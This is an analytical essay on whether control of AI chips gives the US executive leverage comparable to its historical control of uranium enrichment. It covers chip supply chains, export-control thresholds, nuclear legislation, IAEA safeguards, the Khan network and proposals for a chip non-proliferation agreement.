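# AI chips as a chokepoint for executive power: how far the comparison with uranium enrichment holds

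## What a chokepoint is, and how AI chips and enriched uranium are made

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction, either plutonium or uranium enriched in the isotope U-235. Few states have built the large, costly plants needed to make it. A government that controls those plants can largely decide who can have nuclear weapons, and US law has put that control under the president since the 1940s.

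Advanced artificial intelligence also depends on a physical input. Companies train and run their most capable models on AI chips, which are processors designed to do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel, and only a few firms can make the best ones. This has led researchers and officials to compare the chips with uranium. If controlling enrichment means controlling the bomb, does controlling AI chips mean controlling AI? And does that control fall to the executive, meaning the head of government and the agencies that act on that person's orders? In the United States, these are chiefly the president, the Commerce Department and the National Security Council, which is the president's staff for security policy.

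A chokepoint is a step that every route to a product must pass through and that one party can close. A strait, for example, is a chokepoint only if ships have no other channel and one party can block it. Executive leverage is what an executive can make others do by granting or withholding something, without a new vote of the legislature. A chokepoint can still give a president little leverage if a court, a foreign government or a private company decides when it closes.

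### Enriching uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent U-235. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so plants have to separate them by their slight difference in weight. They usually do this by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, tall cylinders in which the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect thousands of them in stages. Fuel for power reactors typically contains 3 to 5 percent U-235, and weapons material contains about 90 percent. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, treats 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", the amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb.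 Producing that much at 90 percent enrichment from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 SWU if the plant leaves 0.3 percent U-235 in its waste.

### What an AI chip does, and why one is never enough

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To train or use the model, a computer multiplies large tables of numbers, and nearly all the work is repeating one small step, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these steps at a time, while an AI chip does many thousands. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to an Nvidia datasheet (2024), and can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

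That is still far too slow for a leading model. A training run of 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) would take one H100 about 3,200 years at its theoretical peak. Twenty thousand H100s would need about two months, and longer in practice, because real workloads do not reach the peak. Leading models also need more memory than one chip has. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each fills two terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model takes 25 chips. Those chips have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the wiring between them matters almost as much as the chips do.

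Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute (computing work) behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months over 13 years, while chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up most of the difference by buying more chips.

Running one copy of a finished model takes fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a copy needs perhaps a few dozen, but a popular model needs thousands to serve its users. They cite company estimates, now several years old, that running models took 60 to 90 percent of machine-learning work.

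### From design to data center

Engineers at a design company such as Nvidia lay out an AI chip's circuits. Nvidia sends its H100 design to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which makes the chip using 4N, a production process it tailored for Nvidia. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer with light. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps of coating, etching and testing over several months before TSMC cuts it into individual processors.

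A fast processor sits idle when data reaches it slowly, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. Most of this memory comes from two South Korean companies and one American company. A manufacturer then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring, a step called packaging. Server builders put four or eight finished H100s into a machine, and a data center operator connects thousands of these machines and supplies the power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division announced draws more than 25 megawatts, at 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine, before networking, storage and cooling.

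An enrichment plant operates on one site under one government, while an H100 AI chip crosses several borders before it can be used. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan could each delay its production at a different step, so the United States does not necessarily have sole control of a chokepoint in the chip supply chain.

### Counting chips: total processing performance

Controlling an item requires a way to measure it. For uranium the measures are kilograms and the percentage of U-235. For AI chips the US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP:

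TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry, by convention, counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on a manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest result counts.

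Nvidia lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. According to a datasheet footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros, and the speed halves without it. The export rules disregard sparsity, so the relevant speed is about 990 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, or 16,000 in round numbers. At 8 bits, the speed doubles but the numbers are half as long, so the TPP is the same. A seller therefore cannot change a chip's TPP by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

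TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips. Earlier US rules limited exchange speed, and Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed under the limit. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, dropped that limit in October 2023. It turned instead to TPP, performance density and whether the maker had designed or marketed the chip for data centers. For certain sales to China, BIS has since limited memory speed as well as TPP (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

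TPP also adds up across chips, so regulators can set a limit for a whole cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November 2026 rule, covers remote access, which means renting computing power from chips in someone else's data center. The rule is aimed at companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a license is required above a total of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s (roughly 95 eight-chip servers).

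### Five tests of the comparison

How far AI chips resemble enriched uranium depends on five things: necessity, concentration, visibility, separability and discretion.

An item is necessary if nobody can make the product without it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are otherwise sceptical of the nuclear analogy, but they accept that an advanced model requires advanced chips just as a bomb requires enrichment or the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel. Unlike a bomb, however, a model can be copied, and once a company has published the model's weights, a user needs only enough chips to run it. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialized systems perform impressively with far less compute than the leading models use. Whether advanced chips are necessary may therefore depend on whether the aim is to build the most capable model in the world or to obtain one that can do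 serious harm.

Concentration means how few sources exist at the narrowest step. Sastry and colleagues point to chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication, where a few companies dominate. A chokepoint also depends on whether a government can give those suppliers orders or threaten something they value, and on how long a rival would need to build its own source.

Visibility is whether an outsider can measure who has how much. Sastry and colleagues think large AI clusters are easy to find, because they fill buildings the size of several football fields, use tens of megawatts and need permits, though they concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Smaller clusters are much harder to spot. At the same 10.2 kilowatts per server, a cluster at the 12-million-TPP line draws only about one megawatt, as much as many ordinary industrial buildings. Uranium is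 different, because the enrichment plant is large but a significant quantity of metal at 90 percent takes up only about a liter and a half. Chips have no equivalent of a significant quantity, because a developer with half as many can, up to a point, run them for twice as long.

A regulator must also be able to tell dangerous use from ordinary use, which is the test of separability. Klyman and Piliero see the sharpest contrast with nuclear technology here. Power reactors can run without bomb-grade uranium, so states can accept fuel and agree not to enrich, whereas the same AI system may help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They slightly overstate how separate the nuclear uses are, because a plant that has enriched uranium to 4.5 percent has already done more than two thirds of the separative work needed to reach 90 percent, with the same kind of machine. Still, inspectors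 can measure enrichment from a sample, and no comparable test exists for a chip. CSET notes that the 2023 controls covered some high-performing gaming chips as well as data center chips. The November 2026 rule is meant to separate by use, with an exemption for the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies. Applying it requires knowing what a data center's customers are running, and Sastry and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring raises privacy concerns.

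The last feature of a chokepoint is discretion, meaning whether the executive can close it alone. Writers on compute often leave this open. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for governments, lawmakers, standards bodies and company managers alike, though they list the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through chips. The November 2026 rule shows the US executive acting without Congress. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. BIS released the rule in mid-November, scheduled it to take effect on publication on November 19, and invited comments until January 19, 2027, two months after that date. A later administration can undo such a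 rule in the same way. This one removes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the Biden administration that BIS never enforced.

### Abroad and at home, new chips and old ones

The executive gains leverage over foreign states by refusing export licenses for chips. To use chips as leverage over an American AI company, a president would instead need the power to ration them, to make cloud providers report on their customers, or to order a provider to cut a customer off. These powers would mostly affect private companies. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. The power to refuse a license for a Chinese buyer also gives the executive leverage over the American seller, who wants the license too. The November 2026 rule puts milder pressure on American companies. It adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia,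 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with US headquarters or a US parent if they meet reporting conditions.

Controlling new supply also differs from controlling the installed base, meaning the chips already delivered and working. A government that stops sales leaves those chips running. How much that matters depends on how fast the need for compute grows. If the compute for a leading model doubles every six months, as it did in the period that Sastry and colleagues describe, then the share of that compute a fixed stock of chips can supply falls to a quarter of its original level in one year and a sixteenth in two. If growth slows, or developers learn to do more with less compute, old chips stay useful for longer and a ban on new ones takes longer to have an effect.

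Controlling chips that are already installed means controlling whoever holds them. Sastry and colleagues observe that the person in possession of a chip can always shut others out, by unplugging it if necessary. US officials cannot unplug a machine in Johor or São Paulo, so the November 2026 rule puts the duty on the owner or operator. A foreign data center that starts selling large amounts of compute to Chinese companies now needs a license for chips it installed earlier. One that was already doing so has 90 days to obtain a license or face future export restrictions. The stated penalty for these existing arrangements is therefore the loss of new chips, which matters to an operator only as long as it wants more.

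## How the US government controlled fissile material, and what that gave presidents

Congress settled who would control fissile material in the United States with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which President Harry Truman signed on August 1. Congress had rejected an earlier draft, backed by the Army, because it would have given the military too much say, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry that the historian Alex Wellerstein began for the document collection The President and the Bomb. The version that passed put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of both bombs and peaceful uses.

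### Government ownership under the 1946 Act

The AEC became the owner of all "fissionable material" under US jurisdiction. The term covered plutonium, uranium enriched in U-235 and anything else the AEC later added. People who already held some lost title to it and received compensation. The AEC also owned every plant that produced the material, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private citizens could possess the material only with the AEC's permission, and they could not import it, export it or help to produce it in another country.

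Congress extended this control to the steps before and after enrichment. Anyone transferring or exporting mined uranium ore needed a license, and the government reserved the uranium in public lands for itself. The AEC could distribute fissionable material for research and medicine, but only in amounts too small for a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who broke its rules.

Congress controlled knowledge in much the same way. The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the AEC decided it was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on restricted data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Congress also revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or using it in weapons.

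The president's powers within this system were few but important. At least once a year he determined how much fissionable material the AEC would produce, and the AEC could make bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew each year. He could also order the AEC to give the military material or finished bombs for whatever purpose he thought national defense required. If the War or Navy secretary objected to an AEC action, the president made the final decision.

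Five commissioners, confirmed by the Senate for staggered terms, ran the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) day to day. The president could remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The AEC could license a new commercial use of fissile material only after the president had sent Congress a report on it and 90 days of the session had passed. The executive branch owned the material, but the president personally controlled only how much of it the AEC made and what the military received.

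### Private ownership with public licenses

Secrecy did not stop other countries for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and several European countries started civilian programs of their own. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how President Eisenhower changed course with his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, offering American help to countries that wanted nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the government share equipment, materials and know-how under conditions, and let American companies own reactors. Congress kept government ownership of the fuel, and enrichment technology stayed secret.

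The requirement that the government own special nuclear material ended ten years later, when President Johnson signed a bill permitting private ownership in August 1964. He called the requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" but said the government would keep the necessary control (Johnson, 1964, *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*). The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act (1964) did not change the federal government's power to license and safeguard the material and restrict its export. In 1967 Congress also dropped the rule that the president determine in writing each year how much material the AEC would produce, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

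A utility could now own its fuel but still needed a license to hold it, and the government still ran the only enrichment plants in the country. Licensing is closer to how US officials control AI chips today, since Nvidia and its customers own the chips and the government decides on exports.

### How much work a bomb takes, and how much a reactor takes

The figure of roughly 5,400 SWU for one significant quantity comes from a formula that compares what goes into a plant with what comes out:

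SWU = P × V(xP) + T × V(xT) − F × V(xF)

V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste (called tails) and natural uranium feed, and each x is the fraction of U-235 in that stream. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the uranium becomes purer in either isotope, so the formula gives the plant credit for depleting the tails as well as for enriching the product. The amount of feed follows from the fact that no U-235 disappears:

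F = P × (xP − xT) / (xF − xT), and T = F − P

Producing a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, which contains 25 kg of U-235, takes roughly 5,360 separative work units (SWU). At 90 percent enrichment, that U-235 is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium. With natural uranium at 0.711 percent and tails at 0.3 percent, the plant needs about 6,060 kg of feed and discards about 6,035 kg as tails. The separative work is the mass of the product plus the tails minus the feed, each multiplied by its value function V (1.758, 5.771 and 4.869 respectively), or about 49 + 34,830 − 29,520. *HALEU* (Carlson 2024), a paper on the more highly enriched fuels that some new reactors need, gives 5,370 SWU from 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium.

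Power reactors need far more enrichment work. A large reactor of 1,300 megawatts uses about 25 tonnes of low-enriched fuel a year, according to Citizendium's *Separative Work Units (SWUs)*. At 4 percent enrichment and the same tails, the formula gives 5.3 SWU per kilogram of fuel, or about 130,000 SWU a year for the reactor. A plant that fuels one such reactor therefore does enough work each year for about two dozen significant quantities.

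The size of an enrichment plant is a poor guide to its purpose. Any country that enriches uranium for its own power stations has more than enough capacity for weapons, while a plant built only for weapons can be small enough to hide. A very small plant is suspicious if the country claims to be making reactor fuel, because it can't make enough to run a power station, but the country can call it a pilot project.

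Starting with enriched fuel shortens the route further. Carlson calculates that 815 kg of uranium at 5 percent can yield a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium with 835 SWU, if the operator accepts wasteful tails of 2 percent. The uranium is about 3 percent of the reactor's yearly fuel by weight, and the enrichment would on paper take the plant that supplies the reactor less than three days. In practice it would take longer, because the operator would have to reconnect the centrifuges or pass the gas through them repeatedly. Starting from 19.75 percent, the work falls to 345 SWU. Inspectors class uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent.

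So civil and military enrichment differ in how far the operator goes and in where the product ends up. Someone has to check both.

### What inspectors count, and what they miss

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states' nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. Each state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors add what came into a plant during a given period to the opening stock, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find at the end. They call the difference material unaccounted for. They count fuel assemblies, take samples, seal containers and review camera footage to test whether the state's declarations are true.

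Inspectors visit more often when a state could turn the material into bomb parts more quickly. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, and three to twelve months for uranium below 20 percent enrichment. Those estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 75 kg of U-235 for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment.

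This system is good at catching a state that removes a large amount of declared material at once, but weaker against one that takes a little at a time. Plants that handle uranium as gas or powder can't measure it perfectly, so some material is always unaccounted for, and an operator can try to hide gradual diversion within the measurement error. The IAEA's list of concealment methods also includes false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for an inspection.

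The IAEA's quantities are partly a matter of budget. An advisory group proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg. Adopting 4 kg would require the IAEA, already short of money, to inspect about twice as often. Moore sees an arguable "hole" in the current threshold because a state might divert enough plutonium for a weapon while staying below it.

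The worst failures involved secret programs and had little to do with thresholds. In the 1990s the IAEA learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons program. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons program at the funder Longview Philanthropy, blames the system's reliance on governments to declare the sites and materials that inspectors checked. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and faster access, but it binds only the 140 or so states that have accepted it. Some states are largely outside the inspection system. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA checks only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and selected facilities in the five states that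 the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, whose governments may withdraw material from those facilities.

A state can also move closer to a bomb without breaking any rule. The NPT permits national enrichment for peaceful purposes, so a government can build the plants, stockpile low-enriched uranium and decide about a bomb later. Accounting can show that the material is still there, but not what the government intends to do with it.

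### The American supply monopoly and how it ended

According to SIPRI, before the US government turned to controlling enrichment, it secretly tried in the 1940s to gain control of all the world's exploitable uranium, and gave up when it learned that uranium was far more widespread than it had thought. Enrichment plants were much rarer than ore. The Atomic Energy Commission had built three of them for weapons, at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth, and by the 1950s they could enrich far more uranium than the military needed.

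Presidents used the surplus to influence other countries' nuclear programs. A foreign buyer's government first had to sign an agreement with the United States that limited the material to peaceful uses and allowed inspections. The fuel was cheap enough to discourage other countries from building enrichment plants. When six West European countries considered a joint plant in the mid-1950s, the United States offered them ample low-priced uranium and the project lost momentum. In 1955 the United States also invoked a wartime agreement to stop Britain from helping France build a plant. France built one alone, which opened between 1964 and 1967 and supplied uranium for its first hydrogen bomb in 1968. SIPRI concluded that the policy delayed the spread of enrichment but did not stop it.

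In the early 1970s the United States was still the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale, but then it ran out of capacity. The GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the shortage in a 1975 report. New rules required customers to sign contracts of at least ten years, eight years before delivery. Customers who wanted deliveries up to mid-1982 had to sign by June 30, 1974. The AEC estimated that its plants could supply power stations with a combined capacity of 290,000 megawatts, or about 320,000 if it changed how it ran the plants. By the deadline it had signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000.

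In June 1974 the AEC suspended new long-term contracts, except for Egypt, Israel and Iran, to which President Nixon had made commitments. It signed provisional contracts for four reactors in those countries while American utilities waited. The AEC allocated the remaining capacity partly on diplomatic grounds. A strict queue would have given Japan 25 of the 27 contracts it wanted and Western Europe one of 33, so after consulting the State Department the AEC moved six contracts away from Japan, five of them to France, West Germany and Spain. It offered 45 other foreign customers contracts that depended on a later decision to allow plutonium as reactor fuel, and Nixon promised to supply those customers whatever regulators decided.

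The president's control of nuclear fuel is one of the clearest cases of executive leverage from a physical chokepoint. The president chose who got fuel and could favor Egypt over a utility in Ohio without a vote in Congress. But the government promised more fuel than its plants could produce. The AEC stopped taking long-term orders and said that private industry would build the next plant, but no company had made a firm commitment. The GAO warned that the United States might lose "the leverage that a dominant supplier position provides" in influencing other countries' nuclear policies, including on weapons.

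The United States already had competitors. West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands had founded Urenco in 1970 to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and France led a group of countries that founded Eurodif in 1973 to build a large plant at Tricastin. SIPRI finds that they wanted independent supply and commercial advantage, and that their motives had little to do with non-proliferation. The Soviet Union had also broken the American monopoly by selling enrichment to France. Wald's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* traces the decline of American enrichment to the refusal of foreign orders, after which European customers built their own plants. But both European ventures existed before the US closed its order books, which counts against the refusal as the whole explanation. The closure made the ventures look prudent and sent them customers.

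Some of President Ford's advisers argued in a memo, now at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, that the country was losing orders to Russia, France and Germany, and with them a dominance it wanted to keep for national security reasons. The government started taking orders again only after about five years. By 1979, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff were reporting that Europeans saw American requirements as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive" and might shift toward independence.

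According to Government Executive (1997), by 1990 Congress feared that American utilities were buying too much enrichment abroad, and Smith Barney suggested in a report that selling the government's plants could raise more than $5 billion. Congress created a government company, USEC, in 1992 and sold it to investors in July 1998. The Treasury received about $1.9 billion, according to a later GAO report. USEC failed to replace its old plants with centrifuges or lasers, closed them and went bankrupt. By Wald's account, the United States had hardly any enrichment capacity left, and a Russian state company had about 40 percent of the world market.

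### Pakistan and the Khan network

Secrecy also failed to keep centrifuge technology under American control. A centrifuge plant uses about 90 percent less electricity than the older gaseous diffusion plants and can be much smaller, which makes it easier to hide. In 1960 the AEC classified its centrifuge research and asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. But those governments kept developing the technology, and within a decade they were planning to use it to sell enrichment services.

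Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for an engineering contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In the mid-1970s he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which European firms made the parts. Pakistan bought components, many with ordinary industrial uses, from suppliers in several countries, and by the 1980s its plant at Kahuta was producing highly enriched uranium. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. No American official had to approve any of this, because the ownership rules of 1946 applied to material and plants in the United States, and the fuel contracts applied to countries that wanted American fuel.

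From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They also supplied Libya with a weapon design. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in early 2004.

Presidents also had leverage over Pakistan through aid. The Carter administration cut off aid in 1979 because of the enrichment program. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the Reagan administration wanted Pakistan's help and restored the aid. From 1985, presidents certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, until George H. W. Bush declined to in 1990. US policy therefore failed in Pakistan partly because the government did not keep the technology out, and partly because presidents decided that Pakistan's help in Afghanistan mattered more.

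The severity of this failure is debatable. Robichaud thinks the export controls held up surprisingly well against Khan's network, and the record of Khan's customers partly supports this view. Libya gave up its program and North Korea used plutonium for its first test, so the public evidence doesn't show that the network led to a bomb outside Pakistan. But the network did give Iran a starting point for an enrichment program that has occupied American presidents for more than two decades.

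### Where the president's power came from

The President and the Bomb argues that the 1946 Act, though often cited as the legal basis for the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, covers their manufacture and custody (who physically holds them) but not their use. Truman kept almost the whole stockpile with the AEC because he feared that the military might use it prematurely. From Eisenhower onward, the armed forces held nearly all of it but still needed presidential authority to use a weapon. The 1954 Act had barely changed the relevant provisions, so the change in custody was a presidential choice.

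Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb enlarged the presidency as a whole, through the secrecy that surrounded it and the habit of leaving its use to one person. That broad claim about political culture is hard to test, but the history of fissile material allows a test of whether the president's command of the weapons depended on a continuing monopoly of enrichment. Private companies began to own fissile material in 1964, the president's yearly decision on production ended in 1967, the US monopoly on supply abroad collapsed in the 1970s, and the government sold its enrichment business in 1998. If the president's command had depended on the monopoly, at least one of these changes should have weakened it, but none took it away.

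Without fissile material, there would have been no arsenal to command. Once the government had a stockpile, though, the president's authority over it rested on his role as commander in chief and on the practice that Truman established. Leverage over foreign governments, by contrast, depended on the US having enrichment to sell in a given year and on the buyer having no other supplier, so it faded within a decade.

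Secrecy gave the executive a third kind of power, mostly over its own citizens. Restricted data covered anyone's work on the subject, and a company that wanted an AEC contract or license had to agree in writing not to let anyone see such data until the FBI had investigated that person and the AEC had approved the access. Congress had protected itself somewhat by requiring the program to keep it informed. Secrecy did little against determined foreign governments, and SIPRI finds that it had no demonstrable effect on the Soviet weapons program.

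Fewer countries built the bomb than American officials had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 states with a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight that might acquire weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually did, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against building the bomb. He credits American and Soviet security guarantees, sanctions, the threat of force and, above all, a norm against acquiring the weapons.

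The best evidence for his view is the countries that could have built nuclear weapons but did not. West Germany and the Netherlands became partners in Urenco, which gave them access to one of the best enrichment technologies in the world, so control of the material cannot explain why neither built a weapon.

But supply controls had helped to shape the conditions in which governments made these choices. A country that could buy cheap American fuel had less reason to build an enrichment plant, and without one it would have needed years rather than months to make a bomb. That gave allies time to object and governments time to change their minds. Robichaud himself describes the pressures as mutually reinforcing, with controls and sanctions making a bomb more expensive and alliances making it less valuable. We can't know how many of the countries that abstained would have chosen differently without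 the controls. Pakistan's prime minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that his people would eat grass or leaves if they had to in order to get a bomb, and for a government that determined, the controls mainly added cost and delay. They probably mattered most to governments that were undecided, such as Sweden's in the 1950s and 1960s.

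## The arguments for and against comparing chips to uranium

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee the most powerful AI. They were comparing AI as a whole with nuclear technology. Supporters of a narrower comparison think chips could give governments something physical to count and withhold, as enrichment plants did for the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which build on the chip comparison.

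Some advocates of strict limits on AI more bluntly call parallel processors the enriched uranium of AI. They argue that producing fissile material was harder than working out the physics of a simple bomb. It required huge factories, while research took less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget by their figures. They say modern AI also rests on a simple, widely known design, so a government would fail if it tried to police researchers but might succeed if it policed chip factories. This version of the comparison is probably wrong to equate chips with the uranium itself.

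### Chips as centrifuges

Sastry and colleagues compare the two technologies step by step in an appendix to their 2024 paper. Uranium ore becomes a concentrated powder called yellowcake, which enrichment turns into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model whose abilities fall below or above some level of concern. Both processes are long and expensive, and their products can do good or harm.

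They add that the match is inexact. Chips do the processing, and data is the material they process, so one chip resembles one centrifuge and a data center resembles an enrichment plant. On that reading, compute corresponds to separative work and the trained model to the enriched uranium.

If chips are like centrifuges, the relevant precedent is the control of centrifuges. Pakistan got around those controls partly by buying ordinary industrial goods, but nobody can assemble an H100 that way. Some steps in making AI chips have only one manufacturer, whereas Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tries to control.

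The comparison also suggests an AI counterpart to breakout time, the minimum time a state needs to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. A cluster of 750 H100s, about the size at which the November 2026 rule on remote access starts to require a license, would take a little over four years at its theoretical peak to perform 10^26 operations. At 30 percent of peak, which Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, it would take about 14 years. But physics roughly fixes the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs, while American officials chose 10^26 in 2023 as the threshold for which models companies had to report. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that threshold. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, took less than a thousandth of that compute.

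Sastry and colleagues themselves list other weaknesses in the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so customs officers can't find them with radiation detectors, and inspectors can't use the many IAEA methods that depend on radioactive emissions. This contrast is sharper for plutonium than for highly enriched uranium, which gives off mostly weak gamma rays that a few millimeters of lead can stop.

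They still find the analogy encouraging, because there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years and they think the control regime is partly responsible. The regime and the norm against the bomb probably both helped, but AI has no comparable norm. Hatz finds that scholars often note that there is no agreement on AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

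Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases a proposal on the analogy. The NPT restricts its members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield, also a lead author on the Sastry paper, suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" with the same structure. A country would have to regulate its leading AI developers to standards set by a new international AI agency. If it didn't, members would stop selling it large quantities of the best chips until it complied.

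He would build this up from existing export controls over several years. Each chip would first get a unique identifier and an entry in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Members would then record who was responsible for each chip, audit suppliers at random, and later require security features in the hardware. The last step would be to withhold chips from countries that had not joined.

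Belfield sees two advantages of chip controls over nuclear controls. The companies that matter are in only five places (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), so only a few governments have to agree. Chips are also hard to stockpile, because a company that stops buying new generations soon falls behind. Highly enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely, so a supplier loses its leverage over the buyer once it delivers. In this respect AI chips are more like reactor fuel, which a utility has to keep buying. American presidents had leverage through reactor fuel until other countries began to sell it.

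Belfield admits that his plan would encourage smuggling and cheaper methods of training, that countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent it, and that China might see it as hostile. He answers that the existing controls already cause these problems and that his plan at least offers excluded countries a way back in. He also says the case would be much weaker if extra compute stopped producing better models, or if developers found much more efficient training methods.

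The objection about fairness may be harder to answer than Belfield allows. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread. Belfield thinks his agency is more likely to start with American allies and without China. An agreement on those terms might slow China down, but China would have little reason to treat it as legitimate.

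### Can a supplier shut anyone out?

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kahn and Horowitz reject the nuclear model for AI altogether. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get without them. In their view, AI has no such input. They accept that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate advanced chipmaking, but they point to reports of large-scale smuggling into China and expect Chinese companies to catch up in time. Better algorithms can also make up for some of the missing hardware.

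These arguments make the nuclear chokepoint look tighter than it was. They treat uranium ore as the scarce item, but the real constraint was enrichment, and the American monopoly on selling enrichment services ended in the 1970s. The nuclear chokepoint was therefore temporary too, and it is unclear how long the one in chips will last.

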